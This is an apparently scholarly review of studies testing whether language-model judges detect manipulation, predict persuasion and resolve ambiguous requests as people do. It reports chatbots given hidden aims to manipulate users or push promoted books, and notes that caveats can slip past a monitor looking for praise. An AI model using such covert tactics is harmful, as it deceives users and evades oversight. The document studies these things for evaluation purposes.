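Google DeepMind checked its own model judge on both clear and borderline cases. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people talk to Gemini 3 Pro while it tried to change their views. To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, they had the judge check each reply for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, creating doubt about the people and institutions around the user, creating doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

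The definitions of these cues set different standards. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so a rater has to know how serious the danger is. An appeal to guilt counts if it makes someone feel they have acted wrongly, whether or not they have, so Irving's guilt trip contains a manipulative cue even if Tonya deserves to feel guilty. This rule makes labelling easier, but it assumes that inducing deserved guilt can be manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

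The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples of replies with and without each cue. Between two and five university professors who study manipulation, persuasion or related subjects had labelled them. The judge's accuracy was 94.8%. When it reported a cue, the experts' labels agreed 93% of the time, and it found 94% of the cues the experts had marked.

A later challenge set contained up to 100 replies for each cue, all flagged by an earlier version of the judge. An updated judge labelled these replies again, and two people labelled each one using written definitions and examples. The updated judge's accuracy against the human labels was only 0.573. When it reported a cue, the people agreed with it about 70% of the time.

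The 43% error rate may not hold for ordinary replies, because the challenge set contained no obviously innocent ones, which the judge would find easiest. The set also left out every cue that the earlier version had missed, so the test could not reveal failures that the two versions shared. But a score of 0.573 is poor even for such a set. If the published figures pool all eight cues and the updated judge flagged more than about 37% of the replies, flagging every reply would have been more accurate. Akbulut and colleagues do not report how often the two people agreed with each other, so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall was due to the judge.

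Experts also labelled a small number of replies from the challenge set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable, though conservative, grasp of the cues. The evidence for that is thin, and both values are so close to chance level that the experts hardly agreed with the judge either. The paper does not report how many replies the experts labelled. With 50, each alpha would have a standard error of roughly 0.14, and a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. Choosing only flagged replies also tends to lower alpha, because it removes the easy cases on which everyone agrees. The safest conclusion is that written definitions did not settle the borderline cases.

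This uncertainty affects the study's main counts. The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the researchers told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate. If laypeople would confirm only 70% of those flags, as in the challenge set, the 8.8% would fall to about 6%, before adding any cues that the judge missed. The finding that instructions to manipulate increased manipulation is more secure, because the difference would remain even if the judge over-flagged equally in both conditions.

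In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) used scores instead of yes/no labels. Thirteen models gave advice to a simulated user, and a GPT-4o judge scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail. Fourteen people, working in pairs, scored 1,680 of the conversations on the same scales.

The total scores, which could run from 0 to 150, were not directly comparable. The judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some people's ranged from 0 to 120. Even people scoring the same conversations used the scale differently, so a score could depend more on who rated the conversation than on what was in it. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised the scores of each person and of the judge by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. Each score then showed how manipulative a conversation was compared with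 the others that the same rater had scored. The judge's standardised scores had a correlation of 0.459 with people's.

The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.459 with people's, which means they account for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is consistent with people, citing a very small p-value. But the p-value is only evidence against a correlation of zero, and with 1,680 conversations even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant. Their analysis also does not include how well the two people in each pair agreed. A correlation of 0.459 would be good if human disagreement limited any model to 0.6, but only about half the maximum if the limit was 0.9. Standardising the scores also removes information about the overall level of manipulation, so the correlation would not show whether the judge gave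 high scores to conversations people thought were harmless.

The judge's instructions encouraged it to find manipulation, warning that even one extra sympathetic sentence could be manipulative and that it should not give zeros lightly. One result suggests that it found manipulation where there was none. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the 13 models, to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependency fell, as they should. But its scores rose for obfuscation and for "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality. Yue and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 may only have been wording its answers more cautiously. If so, the judge wrongly counted caution as manipulation, much as GPT-4 had done with swearing.

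Narrower questions can produce better agreement. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the two human raters had a kappa of 0.91 on whether a chatbot had explicitly apologised, which is clear from the wording, but only 0.54 on what had happened to its original claim. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against nine fairly narrow rules, which forbid things like unprompted flattery, claiming to have a body or hobbies, and using tricks to prolong a conversation. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, and the ranking of the chatbots barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead. A stable ranking does not show that the judges applied the rules as people would. A rule against flattery also does not define manipulation, since an unprompted compliment can be sincere and a manipulative message need not contain one.

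Models can disagree with one another about manipulation. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three model judges reviewed the routes that AI agents took through a simulated New York, where other agents might mislead them. The judges agreed much less about how susceptible an agent was to manipulation than about how efficiently it had headed for its destination, because a detour can be innocent or the result of a trick. The comparison did not include people, but the judges cannot all match people closely if they disagree with one another.

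| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: film dialogues | Fleiss' kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.26 to 0.37, unanimous cases only |
| Khanna and colleagues: reality show | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 | 27% to 42% accuracy in naming techniques |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues: courtrooms | Kappa 0.68 (yes/no); alpha 0.41 (techniques) | 61% to 73% accuracy (yes/no) |
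| Eshuijs and colleagues: AI answers | Alpha 0.23 | 84% match with the majority; 77% by chance |
| Akbulut and colleagues: borderline AI replies | Alpha −0.05 (experts with laypeople) | 57% accuracy (laypeople); alpha 0.15 (experts) |
| Yue and colleagues: AI advice | Not reported | Correlation 0.46 |

Only the film dialogues allow a reasonably direct comparison, and on those, a 2023 model agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another. That result does not show how well a current model would do. Researchers could test one by giving it the film dialogues and the students' instructions. They would also need new conversations, because the dialogues and labels have been public since 2024 and a newer model may have been trained on them.

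### Experts or laypeople?

If experts and laypeople label borderline messages differently, a model cannot match both, so researchers have to decide which group's answers to treat as correct.

The best argument for using experts' labels as the standard is that manipulation often works because the target does not notice it. One category Eshuijs and colleagues used was false credentials, in which a chatbot implies expertise by using technical terms and mentioning studies without citing them. A reader who knows the tactic is more likely to spot it. If laypeople's labels were the standard, a model would be marked wrong for detecting manipulation they had missed, and the most successful manipulation would be labeled non-manipulative. Experts may also find it easier to apply a definition consistently, without letting their opinion of the speaker affect the label.

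One argument for relying on laypeople rather than experts is that a user who tells an AI not to manipulate them is using the word in its ordinary sense and has probably never read an academic definition. Training can also give experts a different concept. Law students, for example, learn a technical meaning of "intent", but that does not make them authorities on the everyday meaning. Experts on manipulation also do not share a single concept, since some think of trickery and others of pressure.

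Expert theories also depend on ordinary judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry begins with a list of tactics that people commonly call manipulation, and a theory has to make sense of examples like these. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) make a related point about free will. Some philosophers argue that if a manipulated person is not free, then neither is anyone whose choices have causes outside their control. To the extent that such arguments rest on ordinary intuitions, whether they are sound depends on which features of manipulation people think take away freedom. Murray and Lombrozo therefore study ordinary judgements in their own right.

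Each argument is convincing about a different part of the task. Experts are better placed to notice features of a message such as a fake deadline or missing evidence, while laypeople have more authority over whether those features make it manipulative in the everyday sense. Researchers could test which part explains a disagreement by showing laypeople what the experts noticed and asking them to label the message again. If the laypeople changed their labels, they had only missed something the experts saw. If they understood the point and still disagreed, the two groups would be using different concepts of manipulation, and an AI that had promised an ordinary user not to manipulate them should follow the everyday concept.

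Akbulut and colleagues plan to improve the training of human raters, which could help people notice more. But if the training only taught laypeople to give the experts' answers, agreement would rise and the data would no longer show the difference between laypeople's and experts' concepts of manipulation. That difference matters because a judge that is more conservative than laypeople, as DeepMind's may be, would pass some messages that their recipients would call manipulative.

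## Can models judge what will persuade people?

Suppose Irving sends Tonya a message about the friend she half promised to help. Researchers could ask a model whether Irving is using guilt, whether the message is persuasive, or whether Tonya will cancel her weekend away. Studies often merge these questions, but the first depends on the message and a definition of guilt-tripping, the second on what readers in general find convincing, and the third on what Tonya does. A guilt trip that fails can still be manipulative, so a model could be excellent at naming techniques but bad at predicting Tonya's decision.

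### Naming the technique

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) looked for 41 persuasion techniques, including guilt, in 1,017 online conversations. In each conversation, one person tried to get another to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Three open models labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns.

Other researchers had labelled 300 of these conversations by hand, using a simpler list of ten techniques. To compare the two sets of labels, Petrova and colleagues merged both into three categories: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Cohen's kappa between the main model, Qwen3 30B, and the human labels was 0.507. The human raters had reached an alpha above 0.70 with one another on all ten techniques, so the model seems to have agreed with them less than they agreed with one another,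 even with fewer categories. Some of this gap may come from the merging, because the two lists do not match exactly.

An expert on persuasion also checked 100 of the model's labels and confirmed 84. This was an easier test because the expert could see the model's answer. Someone who sees the label "emotional appeal" may accept it even if they would have chosen "empathy appeal" themselves. Most of the 16 rejected labels involved similar categories like these.

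The models disagreed most strikingly about guilt. Qwen found it in 104 conversations and the other two models in about 35 each, but all three found it in the same conversation only 16 times. In one message that Petrova and colleagues give as typical, the persuader says that children are dying of hunger every minute and asks whether the other person wants to help stop it. A reasonable rater could call that an appeal to guilt, fear or sympathy.

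Agreement was much higher in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a study in which participants chose an e-book with the help of a shopping chatbot. In some conditions, the chatbot had secret instructions to promote certain titles. Two researchers defined 11 techniques and independently labelled 75 of the chatbot's book descriptions, with an average kappa of 0.87. Three 2026 models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) used the same codebook and had an average kappa of 0.71 with one another.

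| Technique | Kappa between the two researchers | Average kappa between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats that put the reader off a book | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Flat, minimal description | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Claims that a book suits this reader | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Unverifiable claims of a good reception | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Unverifiable claims of a bad reception | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| False positive claims | 1.00 | 0.56 |

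Salvi and colleagues attribute the models' lower agreement mainly to categories that require subjective judgement. That explanation fits the unverifiable claims, but the models agreed as well as the researchers did on whether a description was flat, which is at least as subjective. False claims are less subjective because they can be checked against the book's catalogue entry, but they were rare, which makes kappa unstable.

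For their main analysis, Salvi and colleagues counted a technique as present only if all three models found it. These combined labels had an average kappa of 0.86 with each researcher, almost the same as the kappa between the researchers. This is strong agreement, although the two researchers wrote the definitions together and so probably agree more than two newcomers would. The models were also newer than those in the charity study, and they answered 11 separate yes/no questions instead of choosing one label from a long list.

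### Judging what is persuasive

People agree much less about which arguments are persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Expertise may not help much. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates agreed on which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge for only 100 of 180 pairs.

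A model can still pick the more popular answer. The model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority on 72% of pairs. When the researchers left out one person at a time, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as that person did in 84% of comparisons, counting ties in the model's favour. Crowdworkers also disagreed in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), with an alpha of 0.188, but their combined judgements gave a stable ranking of 22 debaters.

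An argument that readers find persuasive may not change their minds, so *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a record of actual persuasion. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their view marks the reply that changed it. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had been marked. They showed the replies one at a time to eight models, told each model to play the poster, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

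Half the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 59% of the time (a kappa of 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o mini, was right 54% of the time (0.079). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about three quarters of the failed replies persuasive, while GLM-4.7 judged about six in ten of the successful ones unpersuasive.

The errors also varied with the type of appeal. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each reply as appealing to reason, emotion, credibility (such as personal experience or expert sources), or some combination. Replies that appealed only to emotion had succeeded 42% of the time, but the models accepted 24% of them on average. Replies that combined all three appeals had succeeded 57% of the time, and the models accepted 66%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility.

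The conclusion about emotion is based on only about 60 replies. The conclusion about credibility is weaker because only about 13 replies relied on credibility alone, and the models accepted those at almost the same rate as they actually succeeded. The replies that combined all three appeals also contained emotion, so they don't isolate the effect of credibility. Several models accepted too many replies overall, which could also explain the excess.

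Rewording the question changed the errors too. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight predicted fewer successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer to both versions of the question only 41% of the time. It was wrong about 46% of the time on each version, but went from accepting too many replies to rejecting too many.

These scores may be closer to the best achievable than they look, because a poster's reaction can depend on things that the post does not mention. Chen and colleagues did not test how well other people could guess it. But the models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) more than with the posters, so their judgments of what is convincing seem to differ from the posters' in similar ways. These judgments may still be useful as one input to a prediction. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven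 Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025), models rated arguments from the same forum on qualities such as how interesting they were, and a classifier trained on these ratings helped to predict which arguments had succeeded.

### Predicting how far someone's belief will move

People who ask a chatbot for advice may not expect an argument, unlike people who post on ChangeMyView, who ask for one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's beliefs changed when they asked for everyday advice from a chatbot that might be steering them. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET.

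The researchers recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated their statement again.

The experiment had six conditions. In four, GPT-4o had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on AI, and two had a prosocial aim. The remaining two conditions had no hidden aim. In half the conditions, GPT-4o had a profile of the participant, including their values and personality. Participants learned about the hidden aims afterwards.

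On average, ratings moved about 16 points in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when GPT-4o had a harmful aim. The second rating came straight after the conversation, so the study does not show how long the changes lasted.

To check that GPT-4o had followed its instructions, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to six of them (35.3%), but their agreement measured by alpha, which penalises near misses only lightly, was 0.61. The raters largely agreed on which conversations were more manipulative but often differed on the exact score.

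Ratings from a model judge given the same instructions had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. With so few conversations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation also does not reflect how much lower the model judge scored the manipulative conversations. When asked how strongly GPT-4o had pursued its hidden aim, people gave these conversations an average of 4.5 out of 5, while the model judge gave them 2.2.

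Labels for manipulation barely predicted belief change. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o label all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier studies. With the prompt from Wang and colleagues' film-dialogue study, its yes/no answers had a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the change. With the prompt from the courtroom study, the correlation was 0.04. The best prompt, which asked how persuasive the conversation was overall, reached only 0.14. These low correlations don't show that the labels were wrong, because manipulation can fail and honest answers can also change people's minds.

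Asking models directly about belief change worked better. Shen and colleagues gave four models the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o, so even GPT-4o's predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Adding the participant's profile helped DeepSeek a little and made almost no difference to the others.

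The models were worse at predicting the size of the change. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, and those of Llama 3.1 70B by 16.6. Someone who assumed that no one's rating would change would have been off by about 15.7. (All four models would do slightly better than this assumption on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily.)

On average, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were about one point too low, Gemini 2.0 Flash's were two points too high, Llama's were three points too high, and DeepSeek's were about right. These biases are small compared with the typical error. The main problem was therefore that the models could not tell whose beliefs would change, rather than that they overestimated how stubborn or gullible people are.

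Shen and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do. Some of the movement may be noise, because people might not put a slider in the same place twice even if their belief hasn't changed. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Measures of persuasion that disagree

A model that judges one kind of persuasion well may be poor at judging another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) used nine published tests to rank the same 15 models by persuasiveness. In some tests, the models argued for an opinion or rewrote a text to make it more convincing. In others, they had to con a target out of money or trick it into using a secret word. Another language model played the target whenever a test needed one.

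Eight of the nine tests gave reliable rankings, but the average correlation between those rankings was only 0.25. The correlation was moderate among the five tests of rational persuasion (0.56) and close to zero among the three tests of manipulation (0.03). With so few tests, this difference is only suggestive.

This is partly because some models refuse to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the secret-word game and so scored zero. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to argue for false claims but corrected them in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue for them, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to manipulate rather than unable. But leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

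These tests rank models by how well they persuade, not how well they judge persuasion, but they show why a judge that works for one task needs checking again for another. In one test, people judged which of two written justifications was more persuasive, and a GPT-4o judge agreed with 77% of their verdicts (a kappa of 0.62). This is good evidence that GPT-4o can compare written arguments, but little evidence about whether it could predict who would fall for a con.

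### Recognising a tactic without knowing its effect

The most noticeable techniques may not be the ones that work. In the shopping study, 61% of participants chose a promoted book when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade them, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page with promoted books at the top. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. The chatbot praised nearly every promoted book enthusiastically, but the praise had no clear relationship with people's choices, perhaps because it varied so little. The best predictor of their choices was how often the chatbot added caveats to its descriptions of the other books.

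Salvi and colleagues did not control which techniques the chatbot used, so the caveats may not have caused the choices. If the caveats did cause them, a monitor that looked for gushing praise would miss the effective tactic. Each caveat might also be true, so the bias would be visible only to someone who compared how the chatbot described the promoted books with how it described the rest.

Appeals to guilt may be manipulative but ineffective. In the charity study, 33% of the conversations in which Qwen found such appeals ended in a donation, compared with 56% of the others. Donations were rarest when the appeals came late in the conversation, so persuaders may have resorted to guilt because they were already failing.

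Herd's claim is about understanding what manipulation is, which does not require predicting its effects. But an AI that is trying not to manipulate someone has to choose its words before it sees how they react. If it underestimates emotional appeals, as the models did with the ChangeMyView replies, it might tell a sad story expecting it to have little influence and sway the user far more than it intended. It could follow a rule against using such stories to pressure people without predicting their influence. True caveats and brief descriptions are often harmless, so a rule against them would be harder to write. To tell when they are not harmless, the AI would have to predict their effect on the particular user, which the models tested on PUPPET did poorly.

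## Do models read ambiguous requests as people do?

In March, a manager asks an assistant to book a restaurant for "next December". The manager may mean the coming December or the one after.

To work out which December the manager means, the assistant can start with what the manager is likely to want. Few people book a restaurant 21 months ahead, so the assistant might give the coming December a 70% chance before considering the wording. The wording is also evidence. Someone who wanted the coming December could have said "this December" or just "December", so they might say "next December" only 30% of the time. Someone who wanted the later date might say it 60% of the time. The philosopher Paul Grice made this kind of reasoning famous. Listeners assume a speaker is trying to be helpful, and they draw conclusions from what the speaker could have said but didn't.

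Bayes' rule combines the two considerations:

$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{meaning}) \times P(\text{meaning})}{P(\text{words})}$$

The coming December gets 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the later December gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the probability of the coming December is 0.21 / 0.39, or 54%. An assistant who had started from 60% instead of 70% would have reached 43% and booked the later December. The two assistants disagree even though both understand English and reason sensibly.

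When the result is this close, the assistant should probably ask. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the trouble of answering a question. If a wrong booking would lose a $500 deposit, a guess with a 46% chance of being wrong loses $230 on average, while a question takes the manager a few seconds to answer.

### How much disagreement comes from the wording?

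The phrase "next December" comes from AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous. For each pair, a rater decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence of one pair, it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for next December. In the second, they plan to schedule it for next year. Of nine crowdworkers, three said the second sentence followed, four said it contradicted the first, and two said neither. When the researchers changed the phrase to "December next year", all nine said the second sentence followed. When they changed it to "the coming December", all nine said it contradicted the first.

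Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.12 for the original wording and 0.67 for the rewritten versions. When shown an ambiguous sentence and a list of possible interpretations, 93.7% of the crowdworkers on average accepted all the genuine ones. However, the crowdworkers also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were loose paraphrases. A person who picks one label may therefore know that another is reasonable.

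The rise from 0.12 to 0.67 shows that wording caused much of the disagreement about these sentences. It doesn't show how much disagreement wording causes in general, because the researchers sought out ambiguous sentences and had linguistics students write versions to resolve the ambiguity. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, say that no established method separates the effects of ambiguous wording from those of vague guidelines or raters' habits. They add that raters sometimes choose the same label while interpreting the text differently, so agreement can hide ambiguity too. Still, the rewriting clarifies the meaning, as the manager's answer to "Which December?" does, so the result suggests how much a good clarifying question can achieve.

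In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at finding the different readings of ambiguous sentences. Liu and colleagues asked it to write a clear version of each reading and label it. Crowdworkers judged its answers correct on 32% of a sample of 50 examples, compared with 90% for the dataset's own versions. Some models also separated the readings without identifying what was ambiguous. For example, one sentence said that a man "always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", which leaves open whether following his dreams was his mother's advice or his reason for ignoring her. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added that he therefore did, or did not, follow his dreams.

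The 90% is not a score for ordinary people on GPT-4's task. Linguistics students wrote the dataset's interpretations and the researchers revised them, so crowdworkers only had to recognise readings that others had found. The study did not measure how many readings crowdworkers would have found by themselves.

### People and models on the same items

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same underspecified tasks in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. In their test, AmbiBench, people and models label sentences X or Y according to a rule that may be unstated. A sentence about a duck in a canyon might be an X because it mentions an animal or because it mentions an outdoor location. An instruction can name the right feature, or further examples can reveal it.

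When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, but most other models did badly. Both were large and had learned from human feedback, and neither size nor feedback was enough alone. These two models did better than people at inferring the rule from up to 20 examples. Every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner, which would guess until the examples left only one possible rule and then make no mistakes.

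The people in this study were online workers who saw the same bare text as the models, with very little explanation. The format may have been less familiar to them than to a model that had learned from many lists of examples. But when the rule concerned negation and the instruction did not say so, people still labelled every sentence correctly, while the models did no better than chance. A sentence saying that Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio, for example, contains both a proper name and a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. Everyday requests depend on shared assumptions like this, because speakers leave out what they expect listeners to find obvious.

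The choice of test conditions can change whether people or models appear to understand more. In 2024, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported that language models were worse than people at understanding simple statements. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) tested this conclusion in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*. In one item, participants read that Mary had kissed Cleo and Alice, and were asked whether, "in this context", Mary was kissed. The expected answer was no, although people often return a kiss. Two fifths of the items involved kissing, hugging or greeting, and both people and the weaker models gave unexpected answers more often on these.

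Goldberg and colleagues gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half could look back at the statement while they answered the question, and the other half could not.

| Who answered | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| People who could not look back | 73% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could look back | 85% |
| People in the original study | 90% |
| o1 | 100% |

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the original study had overestimated people and underestimated models. They consider it more natural to test people without letting them look back at the sentence, since people mostly reread a sentence when they have failed to understand it. But a language model has the whole text available while it answers, so letting people look back seems fairer. People who could look back did better than Falcon and GPT-4, but not better than o1. GPT-4 did better than people only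 when they could not look back.

Two of the researchers' coders also rechecked the models' longer answers and found that the original study had marked 25% of them too harshly or wrongly. One model had lost its mark for saying that Mary was kissed, though the coders thought its explanation sound. Dentella and colleagues had also used linguists' judgments as the standard when they faulted GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for misjudging whether seven sentences were grammatical. But the new participants disagreed with the linguists on six of the seven and agreed with the models on five. The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), adds that some reasoning models come close to the linguists' judgments when told to answer as an expert would.

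To claim that models read better or worse than people, researchers need human answers to the same items, collected under conditions like the model's and marked by the same rules. *Can LLMs Interpret Figurative Language as Humans Do?* (Bollepally, Sloman-Moll and Yamauchi, 2026) met most of this standard. In the study, 211 students and four models rated the same 240 sentences, some of them sarcastic, idiomatic or full of slang, on the same 40 questions. The average ratings of two random halves of the students correlated at 0.95 to 1.00. GPT-4's correlations with the students were mostly between 0.60 and 0.90 on the sentences that made sense, and were lower for jokes, sarcasm and slang than for plain or emotional sentences.

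Disagreement among the students was far too small to explain that gap. But some questions were not about meaning. One was whether the sentence was relevant to the rater, and there is no reason for a model's answer to match a student's. The correlations also compare averages over whole categories, so they could hide many misread sentences. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, dates from 2023.

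### Asking when the meaning is unclear

Herd's proposal has the AI check with the person in charge whenever their meaning is unclear. People do this routinely but selectively. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes the skill as asking only when the answer would change the result. If someone refers to "the jacket" when several are in view, the listener asks which one, unless the same response would suit every jacket. According to the earlier research it reviews, models ask fewer questions than people in such situations and tend to pick one interpretation and carry on.

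This could happen because models do not notice the ambiguity, or because they notice it and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to tell these explanations apart using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked only for answers, even the models most likely to ask a clarifying question did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

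The models recognised ambiguity less well than these figures suggest. Most of them were worse at identifying clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success came from calling too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 did the opposite and called nearly every question clear. The models' reasons for calling a question ambiguous also differed from people's. Human raters often said that a question had an unclear scope, as when someone asks where the First World War was fought and might want a continent or a single battle. The models mentioned scope much less often and were more likely to say that several people or things shared a name.

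The instruction to answer may also have made clarifying questions less likely. Su and Cardie did not test how often people given the same instruction would ask, and many people would name all three Annie films instead of asking which one the other person meant. The ten models are also old, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1.

Requests for advice gave a similar result. For *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 500 user messages that each lacked some crucial information. Of 20 models, only the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently asked for it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may know a request is vague and still prefer an immediate best guess, so a low score is not always a failure.

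In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that search the literature and write long reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers rephrased their questions after seeing an agent's answer. Of 203 rephrased questions, 176 added information missing from the first attempt, most often the scope (such as the period or population), followed by the correct technical term and then preferences about the answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4.

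Removing the scope or the technical terms from a request usually made the agents' reports less useful for the original question, but the citations stayed about as accurate, so the user would get a well-supported answer to a question they had not asked. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the omission. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. Reports with stated assumptions often lost more quality than reports where the agent showed no sign of noticing, possibly because agents noticed only the worst omissions.

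Some of these lower scores reflect missing information rather than misunderstanding. If someone deletes the time period from a question about the past, a person would also have to ask for it or guess. The agents' failure to ask is therefore better evidence of a weakness than their wrong guesses.

The same distinction matters for agents that act on a computer. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made seven versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted every version with each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and controls its input).

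| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because agents could hardly obey a restriction that no one had mentioned, and a new employee might break it too. Ambiguous constraints are a better test of how agents interpret instructions. In one of these tasks, the instructions put clearly secret material off limits but also described the tools for reading user profiles as resources for the job. An agent could reasonably take that as permission to read the profiles, or it could recognise that the case was borderline and ask.

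Agents seldom asked for clarification when the constraints were unclear. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6% with the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so it depends heavily on the software around a model and is a poor measure of what the model understands. To estimate how much asking helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked with the same system's average result on the complete task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

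People would usually ask more questions when a mistake would matter more, as with the restaurant deposit, but coding agents may not. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied how clearly an instruction identified the system to change and how far the damage from an error could spread. Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear, and hints about how far the damage could spread only weakly affected their behaviour.

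Training can make agents ask more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed for 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on vague instructions but annoy users with needless questions about clear ones.

These recent studies mostly compare models with a standard the researchers chose, not with people given the same requests. They show that models often continue when important information is missing. To find out whether people would stop, researchers could hire people to do the AM-Bench tasks, pay them for finished work and let them ask questions. If they also asked in 10% of cases, the agents' failure to ask would look less like a misunderstanding and more like what impatient people ordinarily do.

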